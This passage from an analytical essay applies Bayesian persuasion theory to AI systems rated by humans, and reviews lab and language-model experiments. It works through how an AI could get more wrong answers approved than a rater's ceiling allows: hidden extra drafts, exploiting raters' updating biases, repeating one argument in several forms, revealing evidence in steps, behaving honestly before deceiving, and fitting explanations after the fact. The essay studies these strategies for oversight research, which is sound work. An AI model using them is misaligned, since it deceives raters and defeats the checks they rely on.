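Suppose a rater sees 1,000 answers, 500 each from two models, and doesn't know which model wrote which. The better model is right 55% of the time and the weaker one 5%, so the base rate is still 30%. The better model gives the favourable message only to its 275 correct answers. The weaker one can then give it to its 25 correct answers and to 300 wrong ones. After seeing the message, the rater's posterior probability that an answer is correct is 0.5, so they approve all 600.

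The pool is at its ceiling, but the weaker model is far above the ceiling that would apply to it alone. The rater approves 65% of its answers, instead of at most 10%. Answers that are both wrong and approved make up 60% of its total, instead of at most 5%, so 92% of its approved answers are wrong. The rater's guarantee that at most half of approvals are wrong holds only for the two models together.

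If each answer carried the name of its model, the rater would approve all of the better model's answers unread, including 225 wrong ones, and the weaker model could get only 25 wrong ones approved. That would lower the total from 300 to 250. Such labels can never raise the combined ceiling, because the wrong-approval ceiling is a concave function of the base rate. The same reasoning applies to subjects and periods of time. A ceiling calculated for a whole month of ratings does not limit wrong approvals in a single week, or on one kind of question, unless the rater treats that week or kind of question separately.

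### Hidden drafts

Now suppose a favourable justification appears in every draft for a correct answer and in 20% of drafts for a wrong one. The AI writes five drafts and shows the best, but the rater assumes it wrote only one. When the rater sees a favourable justification, they calculate a posterior probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68 that the answer is correct, and approve it. For a wrong answer, there is a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance that at least one of five independent drafts is favourable, so approved wrong answers make up 0.7 × 67% = 47% of all answers.

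The model gives these figures for other numbers of drafts:

| Drafts written | Wrong answers with a favourable draft | Wrong and approved (share of all answers) | Correct share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 68% |
| 2 | 36% | 25% | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% | 32% |

With three drafts, the AI can already get wrong answers approved more often than the ceiling allows. The rater's only mistake is about how many drafts there were. Their arithmetic and their belief about what a single draft shows are both correct. Extra drafts would help the AI less if drafts for the same answer tended to succeed or fail together.

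Counting messages can make this mistake worse. The rater expects a favourable message for 44% of answers and receives one for 77%. If they are sure of the base rate, they will realise that something is wrong. If they aren't, and use the count to revise their estimate of the AI's accuracy, they will solve 0.77 = p + 0.2(1 − p) and conclude that the AI is right 71% of the time.

### When the rater suspects hidden drafts

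A rater who knows about the five drafts calculates a posterior of 0.39 and rejects everything. To win approval again, the AI has to limit each draft to giving a favourable justification for only 10.6% of wrong answers. At that rate, at least one of the five drafts is favourable for 3/7 of the wrong answers, which is the ordinary ceiling.

The same holds in Arieli and Stewart's model of selective reporting, where the receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender can run. The receiver's posteriors average to the prior in every equilibrium, so the sender can't exceed the full-commitment payoff. The sender can still reach that payoff if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response (rejection, in the rating task) that the sender likes no better than any response in the optimal scheme.

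In one of their examples, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer needs to be 75% sure it is good. Suppose that after each experiment the seller has a 50% chance of being able to run another. By their formula, a single favourable result would make the product 83% likely to be good if the buyer took it at face value. The buyer allows for unfavourable results the seller may have hidden, and arrives at exactly 75%.

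Arieli and Stewart also consider a sender who may have no experiment to report. Their condition implies that even a tiny chance of this keeps the AI below the ceiling in the standard example. The best signal never leads the rater to reject a correct answer, but the rater has to treat silence as a bad sign, because an AI with only unfavourable drafts would also stay silent. If the AI has no experiment to report for 10% of answers, the approval rate can't exceed 54%.

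Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, let the sender run one public experiment and then some private ones, whose number the receiver doesn't know. They also assume that when disclosed evidence rules out a state, the receiver always treats it as ruled out, even if the disclosure was unexpected. The prosecutor can still reach his full-commitment payoff. But in an example with three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, the sender can fall short of that payoff. When the receiver is about to take the middle action, the sender is tempted to find out the truth privately and disclose it only if it is favorable. A receiver who is unsure enough about the number of private experiments takes this temptation into account. A rating form with a middle grade might therefore make it harder for an AI with hidden drafts to persuade raters than a form that offers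 only approval and rejection.

Dai and colleagues find that the problem disappears if the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, because the sender can then disclose every result and prove that nothing is missing. An AI developer could log the number of drafts and show it to the rater. Both papers assume that the sender can hide results but can't fake them.

### Raters who don't follow Bayes' rule

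A rater may know the signal and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A common way to describe such errors is Grether's model from 1980, which puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

rater's odds = [P(message | correct)/P(message | wrong)]^β × [p/(1−p)]^α.

When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A rater gives the base rate too little weight when α is below 1 and too much when α is above 1. The same holds for β and the message.

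In the standard example the prior odds are 3/7, or 0.43. With α = 0.5 the rater uses the square root, 0.65. The AI can therefore give the favourable message to 65% of the wrong answers instead of 43%, and maximum approval rises from 60% to about 76%. More generally, the highest false-approval rate is

min(1, [(p/(1−p))^α × (1−t)/t]^(1/β)).

With p = 0.3, this gives the following ceilings on wrong approvals, as shares of all answers:

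| Rater | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 30% | 3.3% |
| Neglects the base rate (α = 0.5) | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| Overweights the base rate (α = 2) | 12.9% | 1.4% |
| Overreacts to the message (β = 2) | 45.8% | 15.3% |
| Underreacts to the message (β = 0.5) | 12.9% | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, neglecting the base rate and overreacting to evidence let the AI get equally many wrong answers approved. At 0.9, overreacting lets through three times as many as neglecting the base rate, because a strict rater needs strong evidence and the exponent β exaggerates strong evidence the most. A rater with a threshold of 0.9 wants at most one in ten approved answers to be wrong, but if the rater overreacts, the AI can raise that share to one in three.

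An AI may be able to learn to exploit such errors. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, small models trained to persuade several kinds of simulated decision-maker changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained to persuade only Bayesian ones.

### Which errors leave the method intact

De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find that the concave envelope of the sender's payoff still gives the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve whenever the receiver's belief is a fixed function of the correct posterior, whatever other messages the sender might have sent. An updating rule has this property exactly when multiplying the message's likelihood in every state by the same number leaves the receiver's belief unchanged.

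Grether's model passes this test, as do Bayesian updating from a mistaken prior and "conservative" updating, where the belief lies partway between the prior and the correct posterior. For all these raters, the step on the graph moves from t to the correct posterior at which their distorted belief reaches t. With α = 0.5, that point is 0.396, and the approval ceiling is 0.3/0.396, or 76%. Two messages are still enough, because there are only two states and the rater's belief rises with the correct posterior.

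Some rater errors hurt the AI. Suppose a conservative rater's belief puts one-quarter of the weight on the prior and three-quarters on the correct posterior. Their belief reaches 0.5 only when the correct posterior is 0.567, so the approval ceiling falls to 53%. De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state always prefers a less conservative receiver.

They also point out that an uninformative message can change a biased receiver's belief. The rater with α = 0.5 starts with a belief of 0.3 and moves to 0.396 after reading a justification that accompanies every answer, right or wrong. If the rater's approval threshold were 0.35, they would reject every answer before reading the justification and approve every answer after reading it.

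### One argument in several forms

Some errors fail de Clippel and Zhang's test, and one of them, "correlation neglect", removes the ceiling almost entirely. A rater with this error treats each part of a message as independent evidence, so if the AI states one argument in K different forms, the rater counts it K times. De Clippel and Zhang note that this is equivalent to Grether's model with β = K when the parts are exact copies. In the standard example, the ceiling on wrong approvals rises from 30% for one statement of the argument to 46% for two, 59% for five and 64% for ten. It approaches 70%, which would mean that the rater approves every wrong answer. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a sender facing such a receiver can get close to its best possible outcome.

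Another rater might form a separate belief from each part of a justification and then take the average. These average beliefs still average to p over all the answers, so Markov's inequality still limits approvals to 60%. But the rater loses the guarantee about how many of those approvals are wrong. Suppose each justification has two parts, and the AI distributes them as follows:

| Answers | Part 1 | Part 2 | Number | Rater's belief |
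|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Favourable | Unfavourable | 150 | 0.36 |
| Correct | Unfavourable | Favourable | 150 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | Favourable | Favourable | 150 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 550 | 0.21 |

Taken alone, each favourable part appears with 150 correct answers and 150 wrong ones, which gives a belief of 0.5 that the answer is correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the rater approves only the 150 answers with two favourable parts, all of which are wrong. A Bayesian who knew the signal would conclude from two favourable parts that the answer is wrong.

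### Evidence in instalments

Once the AI is using its best signal, further rounds of argument don't help it persuade a Bayesian rater, but they can help it persuade a biased one. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) finds that a sender often gains by giving conservative receivers information in steps.

The conservative rater from the earlier example shows how approvals of wrong answers can exceed the ceiling. After a message that only wrong answers receive, a Bayesian is certain that the answer is wrong, and nothing can change their mind. The conservative rater still thinks the answer has a 7.5% chance of being correct. If the AI then uses a second message that would go to every correct answer and 4.5% of wrong ones, that message raises the rater's belief to 50%, because the rater isn't fully convinced that no correct answers remain in this group. By this calculation,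 the second round wins approval for about 21 more answers per 1,000, all of them wrong.

The AI can gain more from a rater who neglects the base rate again with each message. If the rater with α = 0.5 reads an empty message first, they take the square root of their odds, which moves them from 0.43 to 0.65. When the real message arrives, they take the square root again and start from 0.81. The empty message thus raises maximum approval from 76% to 87%. With enough empty messages, the rater's belief approaches one half, and the AI can get nearly every answer approved at a threshold of 0.5.

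*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves that a second step makes no difference under "divisible" updating rules, which give the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in parts. Under Grether's model, a second step can help or hurt the sender.

### Raters who are nearly right

Small mistakes in the rater's decisions move the ceiling only slightly. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, consider a receiver who may choose any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best. They show that the sender's best payoff then changes by at most γ divided by the product of the prior probability of the least likely state and the smallest gap in the receiver's payoff between the right action and any other when the state is known. This limit applies whether the receiver's mistakes help or hurt the sender.

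In the standard example, the least likely state has a probability of 0.3, and the gap is 1 if a correct judgement earns the rater 1 and a mistake earns nothing. With γ = 0.03, the theorem limits the change in approval to at most 10 percentage points. A direct calculation gives a much smaller range. A rater who leans towards approval accepts any answer with a posterior probability of at least 0.485 of being correct, so the AI can get 61.9% of answers approved. If the rater leans against approval, the AI has to raise that probability to just above 0.515 and can get 58.3% approved.

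*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) shows that simple recommendations are no longer always enough for a sender who wants to be safe against a receiver whose choices are only approximately optimal. In one example with three states and two actions, senders who use one message per action get at most half of what they could get with a richer signal.

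### Raters who learn from outcomes

A rater who doesn't know the signal may be able to learn from experience if they later find out which answers were correct, but the AI can change its behaviour while they learn. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that the result depends on what the rater's learning method guarantees.

The weaker guarantee is "no regret", which means that in the long run the rater does about as well per answer as they would have with the best fixed response to each message. The stronger one, "no swap regret", also rules out any gain from consistently changing one choice to another. For example, the rater must not be able to look back and see that they should have rejected every answer they approved after a certain message. If the rater has no swap regret, the sender's average payoff can't stay above the full-commitment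 value, even if the sender knows the rater's learning method and keeps changing its signal.

Many common learning methods have only the weaker guarantee, and some of these choose whichever action has the best record so far. Lin and Chen construct a case with two states and three actions where a sender exploits this. For the first half of the rounds, signal 1 means state A and signal 2 means state B, and then the sender swaps the meanings. The old and new records for signal 1 largely cancel out, so the receiver switches to a safe third action, which is what the sender wanted in state B. The sender's payoff is about 0.5 per round, compared with 0 under full commitment. In a two-action example from Chen and Lin's paper, a sender who wants the receiver's action to be wrong raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.625 by changing its signal over time.

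Neither sender resembles an AI that wants approval regardless of the truth. For a rater who only approves or rejects, the weaker guarantee is enough to restore the ceiling, as a short calculation shows. As before, g is the rater's gain from a correct approval and L the loss from a wrong one. Always rejecting would earn zero, so a rater with no regret can't lose money on average in the long run. Therefore

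g × (correct approvals) ≥ L × (wrong approvals).

In the long run, wrong approvals can't exceed the usual ceiling of p(1−t)/t, whatever the AI's reward, because g/L equals (1−t)/t and correct approvals are at most a share p of all answers.

The ceiling applies to the whole run, so the AI can exceed it in a later stretch by telling the truth first. Suppose a rater approves answers with the favourable message as long as at least half of those so far have been correct. The AI tells the truth about the first 500 answers, giving the favourable message to the 150 correct ones. In the next 500, it gives the message to 150 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, spread evenly. Correct answers with the message outnumber wrong ones until the very end, when there are 300 of each, so the rater approves every answer that comes with it. Wrong approvals are 30% of all 1,000 answers but 60% of the second half.

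A language model could also slow the rater's learning by varying its style. In Lin and Chen's construction, the learner keeps a separate record for each message, so with a hundred times as many kinds of message, it needs a hundred times as many answers for the same guarantee on average regret. The wrong-approval ceiling doesn't require such detailed records, because the rater can keep one running total of gains and losses from all approvals and stop approving when it falls below zero. This protects them from heavy losses, but it can make them reject good answers that they would have approved with more detailed records.

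### When the AI interprets the evidence

So far the AI has chosen what evidence the rater receives. It might instead interpret evidence the rater already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. Their receiver starts with a default interpretation and adopts the persuader's if it makes the evidence at least as probable as the default does.

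This leads to a limit on how well the AI's explanation can fit the evidence. Suppose the AI wants the rater to reach a posterior of t, starting from a base rate of p below t. Under the best-fitting explanation, the evidence was certain to appear if the answer was correct, and it appears with wrong answers as often as the threshold allows. The evidence then has a probability of p/t, the highest of any explanation that reaches t. This is the same number as the approval ceiling. In the standard example, the AI can win approval whenever the evidence had a probability of 60% or less under the rater's default interpretation.

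Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a test passes 80% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones, so that it passes half of all answers. A Bayesian rater's probability that an answer is correct is 0.48 after a pass and 0.12 after a fail, so with an approval threshold of 0.5 they reject everything. But whatever the result, the AI can say that correct answers always produce it and that only 43% of wrong answers do. A rater who adopts this story, because the result has a probability of 60% under it and only 50% under their own interpretation, approves every answer, including all 700 wrong ones.

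The ceiling fails here because the AI chooses the interpretation after seeing the result, so the rater's posteriors no longer have to average to the base rate. The two stories contradict each other, since correct answers can't both always pass and always fail. A rater would notice this by comparing the AI's explanations across answers, but might miss it when judging each answer separately. De Clippel and Zhang mention a related model by Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, where the sender chooses the "dictionary" that the receiver uses to interpret messages and can sometimes persuade the receiver completely.

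A stricter threshold helps only when the evidence is simple. At t = 0.9, the AI's story can give the evidence a probability of at most 33%. If a test has two equally likely results, the rater's own interpretation gives each one 50%, so the AI's story fits worse and can no longer win approval. With five equally likely results, the rater's interpretation gives each one only 20%, and the AI could again win approval after any of them. As evidence becomes more detailed, each possible result becomes less likely in advance, so the AI can more easily offer an explanation that fits better than the rater's own.

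## Do people and language models behave as the theory predicts?

People playing the prosecutor game in a laboratory respond to commitment and to the approval threshold in the predicted directions, but usually by less than predicted. Receivers also reject so many favourable messages that the best signal would win far fewer approvals than the ceiling. Most experiments with language models measure how much beliefs or decisions change, not how close the model comes to the best signal.

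### The prosecutor game in a laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues ran the game with 384 students. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. A red ball corresponds to a correct answer in the rating task, and a guess of red corresponds to an approval, so p = 1/3 and t = 0.5. The approval ceiling is 2/3, and at most 1/3 of all rounds can end in a wrong approval.

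Senders used sliders to set how often each colour of ball would produce a red, blue or blank message. Receivers saw these settings before guessing. Each session lasted 25 rounds with changing partners and full feedback, and the analysis uses the last ten. The best signal sends the red message for every red ball and half of the blue ones.

To compare senders with this optimum, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages never change that guess and 1 if they always reveal the colour. The optimal signal gives 0.5, and senders with full commitment averaged 0.34.

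However, senders revealed slightly more than predicted on average by a second measure, the gap between the average posterior for red balls and for blue ones, which was 0.30 rather than 0.25. The two measures can differ because a signal that leaves the posterior just short of 0.5 conveys information but scores zero on the first measure. Some senders fell short of that threshold, and others revealed more than they needed to.

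### Less commitment, and messages that can't lie

In other versions of the game, the sender could secretly change the message after seeing the ball, and this change took effect with a known probability. By the earlier credibility formula, persuasion should collapse here when credibility is below 50%. Some senders could also only hide a ball's colour, not misreport it. The correlations were:

| Credibility | Free messages: predicted | Free messages: observed | No false messages: predicted | No false messages: observed |
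|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could lie, the results fit the theory well. Communication collapsed at 20% credibility, and 80% worked about as well as 100%. When senders couldn't lie, more commitment made them less informative, as predicted, but the drop was only about a quarter of the expected size. The theory also predicts that banning false messages makes no difference under full commitment, but the ban more than doubled the correlation.

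Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders behaved as if they had no commitment, so they sent the red message regardless of the ball when they could lie and revealed the truth when they couldn't. Training on approval could steer an AI away from this mistake even if the AI doesn't understand commitment.

### A stricter receiver

*Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) also reports a test of a stricter threshold. Receivers earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, which raised t to 0.75. The best signal then sends the red message for only one blue ball in six.

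Senders did reveal more, but they made only about a third of the predicted adjustment. The gap between average posteriors rose from 0.30 to 0.42, while the theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Many senders came close to the new optimum, but a smaller group chose signals suited to a threshold of 0.5, which a Bayesian with the stricter threshold would always reject.

### How often receivers followed the message

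In a simpler version with only red and blue messages, a Bayesian receiver would have guessed red after every red message that gave a posterior of at least 0.5, and after no other red message. The actual receivers guessed red after 62% of the red messages that met this threshold and 21% of those that didn't. Some guessed blue even when the message proved that the ball was red.

These figures give a rough estimate of how well the best signal would work against real people. The signal sends the red message in two-thirds of rounds, and receivers also guess red after about 5% of blue messages with a low posterior. Approval would therefore be about 43%, compared with a ceiling of 67%, and wrong approvals would be about 22% of all rounds instead of 33%. Both estimates are probably too high, because 62% is an average over posteriors from 0.5 to 1, and receivers guessed red more often at higher posteriors.

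If a sender always sent the red message, the posterior would stay at 1/3. If receivers accepted 21% of these messages, wrong approvals would occur in about 14% of all rounds. The ceiling assumes that receivers never approve below the threshold. These receivers sometimes did, but they rejected persuasive messages often enough to keep wrong approvals below the ceiling in both calculations. Against such receivers, the most profitable signal is more informative than the best signal against Bayesian receivers, as the earlier model of inconsistent raters predicts.

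Much of the apparent noise comes from differences between people. Fréchette and colleagues estimated a personal threshold for each receiver and found that 89% of receivers guessed in line with their own threshold more than 80% of the time. Only about a third had a threshold within 10 percentage points of what a Bayesian's choices would have implied. Some of the others demanded too much evidence and some too little, so a sender faced something like the mix of strict and lenient raters described earlier.

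Receivers were more vulnerable when they couldn't rely on the announced signal. At 20% credibility with free messages, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian benchmark was too willing to guess red. This version is closest to the situation of a rater who has to guess how an AI chooses its messages.

### Easier tasks and larger audiences

Senders come closer to the optimum when the task is simpler. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) had senders choose from a short menu of ready-made signals, and reports that most learned the best strategy once they had enough experience and feedback about payoffs. Fréchette and colleagues report that senders were also close to the optimum on average in an experiment by Aristidou and co-authors (2019), which built part of the optimal strategy into the task. Training gives a language model far more feedback than any of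 these senders received, but the model has to search over possible texts instead of a short menu.

With several receivers, the theory sometimes predicts that a sender does better by sending each one a different message. Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, compared public and private messages in the laboratory. Public messages worked better, as predicted, when receivers had more to gain from acting if others acted too. Private messages should have worked better when receivers had less to gain from acting if others did, but the two were equally persuasive. The experiment didn't include majority votes, so it didn't test the rotating scheme.

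### Did raters make more mistakes than a Bayesian could?

The models in Wen and colleagues' rating experiment had only 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as early evidence about human raters. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task.

The reading task had two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other came from people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Training raised approval by 6.0 percentage points with the first reading reward, 9.4 with the second and 14.3 in programming, while correctness hardly improved.

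The false-approval rate, measured on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Raters' overall error rates rose as well:

| Setup | Error before training | Error after training | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 50.7% |
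| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 44.5% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 38.5% |

A Bayesian rater who wants to be right and knows the base rate p makes mistakes on at most a share min(p, 1−p) of answers, because they could always approve everything or reject everything. This limit is never above 50%. The error rate on one model's answers can exceed it, as the 58.5% rate does, because raters didn't know which model had written each answer and the limit applies only to both models' answers combined. Giving the two models equal weight brings the error rate down to 50.7%.

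The limit may still be below 50%, depending on the models' accuracy, which we can estimate from the published changes. If accuracy stays the same, the rise in approval plus the rise in errors equals twice the rise in wrong approvals, because any change in rejected correct answers cancels out. Dividing that sum by twice the rise in the false-approval rate gives the share of answers that are wrong. With the task-specific reward, that share is (6.0 + 15.6)/(2 × 24.1), or about 45%.

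| Setup | Estimated accuracy | Bayesian limit at that accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 55% | 45% | 50.7% |
| Reading, general reward | 64% | 36% | 44.5% |
| Programming | 22% | 22% | 38.5% |

This comparison, in which raters now seem to exceed the limit in all three setups, uses the wrong base rate. Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions so that both models were right on 100, both were wrong on 100, and exactly one was right on 50. Half of the answers in the pool were therefore correct, whatever the models' usual accuracy. The researchers later reweighted the judgements to estimate error rates for the models' ordinary output.

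For the mix that raters saw, the limit is 50%. Undoing the reweighting with the estimated accuracies gives average error rates of roughly 51%, 48% and 38%. Only the first is above the limit, and the difference is smaller than the typical sampling error, which is about 2 percentage points with 500 judgements and more if the same rater's mistakes are related.

The ceiling on false approvals is a weak test here. When half of the answers are correct and the threshold is 0.5, a Bayesian could approve every answer without reading it, so even a false-approval rate of 70% doesn't exceed the ceiling. Near-chance accuracy on the reading task is also hard to interpret, because in this sample a rater would do no better than chance either when facing the AI's best signal or after learning nothing useful in three minutes.

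The bonuses support a threshold of 0.5, because they treated wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally. In programming, though, they strongly discouraged raters from admitting uncertainty. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, a verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. A rater who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by answering "unsure". "Unsure" also counted as a rejection, so it was an error whenever the answer was correct.

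The experiment gives better evidence about the direction of training. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, even though raters spent about as much time on the trained model's answers. When the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less. This suggests the imperfect reward caused most of the increase, but it doesn't show how close the trained models came to the most persuasive signal.

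### Language models persuading other models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their experiment on Bayesian persuasion. One model argued for a claim, often a controversial one, and another rated its own stance on a seven-point scale before and after the argument. With Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 raised the average stance by 0.23 points with a single message and by 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points, respectively.

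Cheng and You then trained a model with 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for changing Llama's stance. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The gain also rose, from 1.34 to 1.67, when the receiver was Mistral 7B, which was not used in the training.

These numbers measure changes in stance. Cheng and You define the largest possible gain in theory, but calculating it requires knowing how likely each argument is when a claim is true and when it is false, which nobody knows for most controversial claims.

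We can still check whether the receivers behave like a simple kind of Bayesian. Suppose a receiver's stance is its average belief about the right position on the scale, rounded to the nearest point. A Bayesian's beliefs can't rise on average, and rounding can shift each stance by at most half a point, so no signal could raise the average stance by more than one point. DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 1.27 points and Mistral by 1.81, and even the untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral by 1.21 with one message. These receivers may turn beliefs into stances some other way, may have started out too sceptical of these claims, or may not update by Bayes' rule.

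The results also give some support to the theory. Persuasion generally worked better when the receiver already had medium or high confidence in the claim, and Cheng and You note that the theory predicts larger gains at intermediate beliefs than at very low ones. Their evidence that stronger models plan what to reveal is weaker. These models' messages became less alike over successive rounds, but a model can vary its wording without revealing anything new.

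### Do language models update like Bayesians?

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tests the receiver's behaviour more directly. Its language models play the court in real trials from London's Old Bailey and are given the evidence over three rounds. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution comes first in one condition and last in the other. By the end, the court has received the same evidence in both conditions, so a Bayesian would reach the same verdict.

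Without special instructions, the models responded to the strength of the evidence, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect. When the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with calculated Bayesian posteriors, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated less. The posteriors were calculated using another language model's estimates of each piece's strength, so some of the disagreement may come from those estimates.

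Large models could also follow instructions to update in a biased way, for example by neglecting the base rate. Small models struggled to do this until the researchers trained them. Training reduced their belief error, which is the distance between their beliefs and those a chosen updating rule would give, by 26.5% for degrees of bias they hadn't seen in training. For models trained as persuaders, the study reports changes in belief. Neither measure shows how far a persuader's signal is from the best one it could send.

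### Explanations people like and explanations that help

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compares training on people's preferences with training on the quality of their decisions. In the experiment, participants judged whether short social-media posts, half of them written by AI, came from a person or an AI. Most participants also saw a few hints from a language model about what to look for, but no verdict.

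The researchers trained one version of the model to write hints that people preferred. For another, they used about 21,000 human decisions to build a simulator that predicts how people respond to a post and its hints, then rewarded the model when the simulator predicted a correct decision. People's accuracy with each was:

| What people saw | Posts by people | Posts by AI | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
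| Post only | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Preference-trained hints | 63.0% | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| Decision-trained hints | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |

The first row adjusts for differences between participants and posts. The same adjustment changes the overall figure for decision-trained hints by only 0.1 points. The preference-trained group had only 97 participants, and not all conditions ran at the same time, but the gap is large, at more than nine points.

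People chose the preference-trained hints over hints from untrained commercial models 62.2% of the time. But these preferences contained little information about accuracy. In the preference data, when an AI had written a post and only one of two sets of hints pointed towards an AI author, people preferred that set 50.8% of the time. They had a stronger preference for length, choosing the longer set 58.7% of the time when it was more than 50 words longer.

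This experiment measures decision accuracy, so it can't show how close either model came to a persuasion ceiling. The preference-trained model also got no reward for leading people to a particular verdict. It resembles the earlier AI whose reward gave it no reason to mislead or inform the rater. Training on decisions gave the model a reason to inform people, but the researchers needed posts whose true authors they knew.

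Even the better hints left out much of the available information. A version of the model trained to identify the author on its own was right 85.6% of the time, yet people who read its hints were right only 54.7% of the time. The simulator also overestimated how much the decision-trained hints would help, predicting that people would be right 71.2% of the time instead of 63.7%. Shu and colleagues repeated the method with speeches from the US Congress, asking people to guess the speaker's party. Decision-trained hints raised accuracy from about 51% to 62%.
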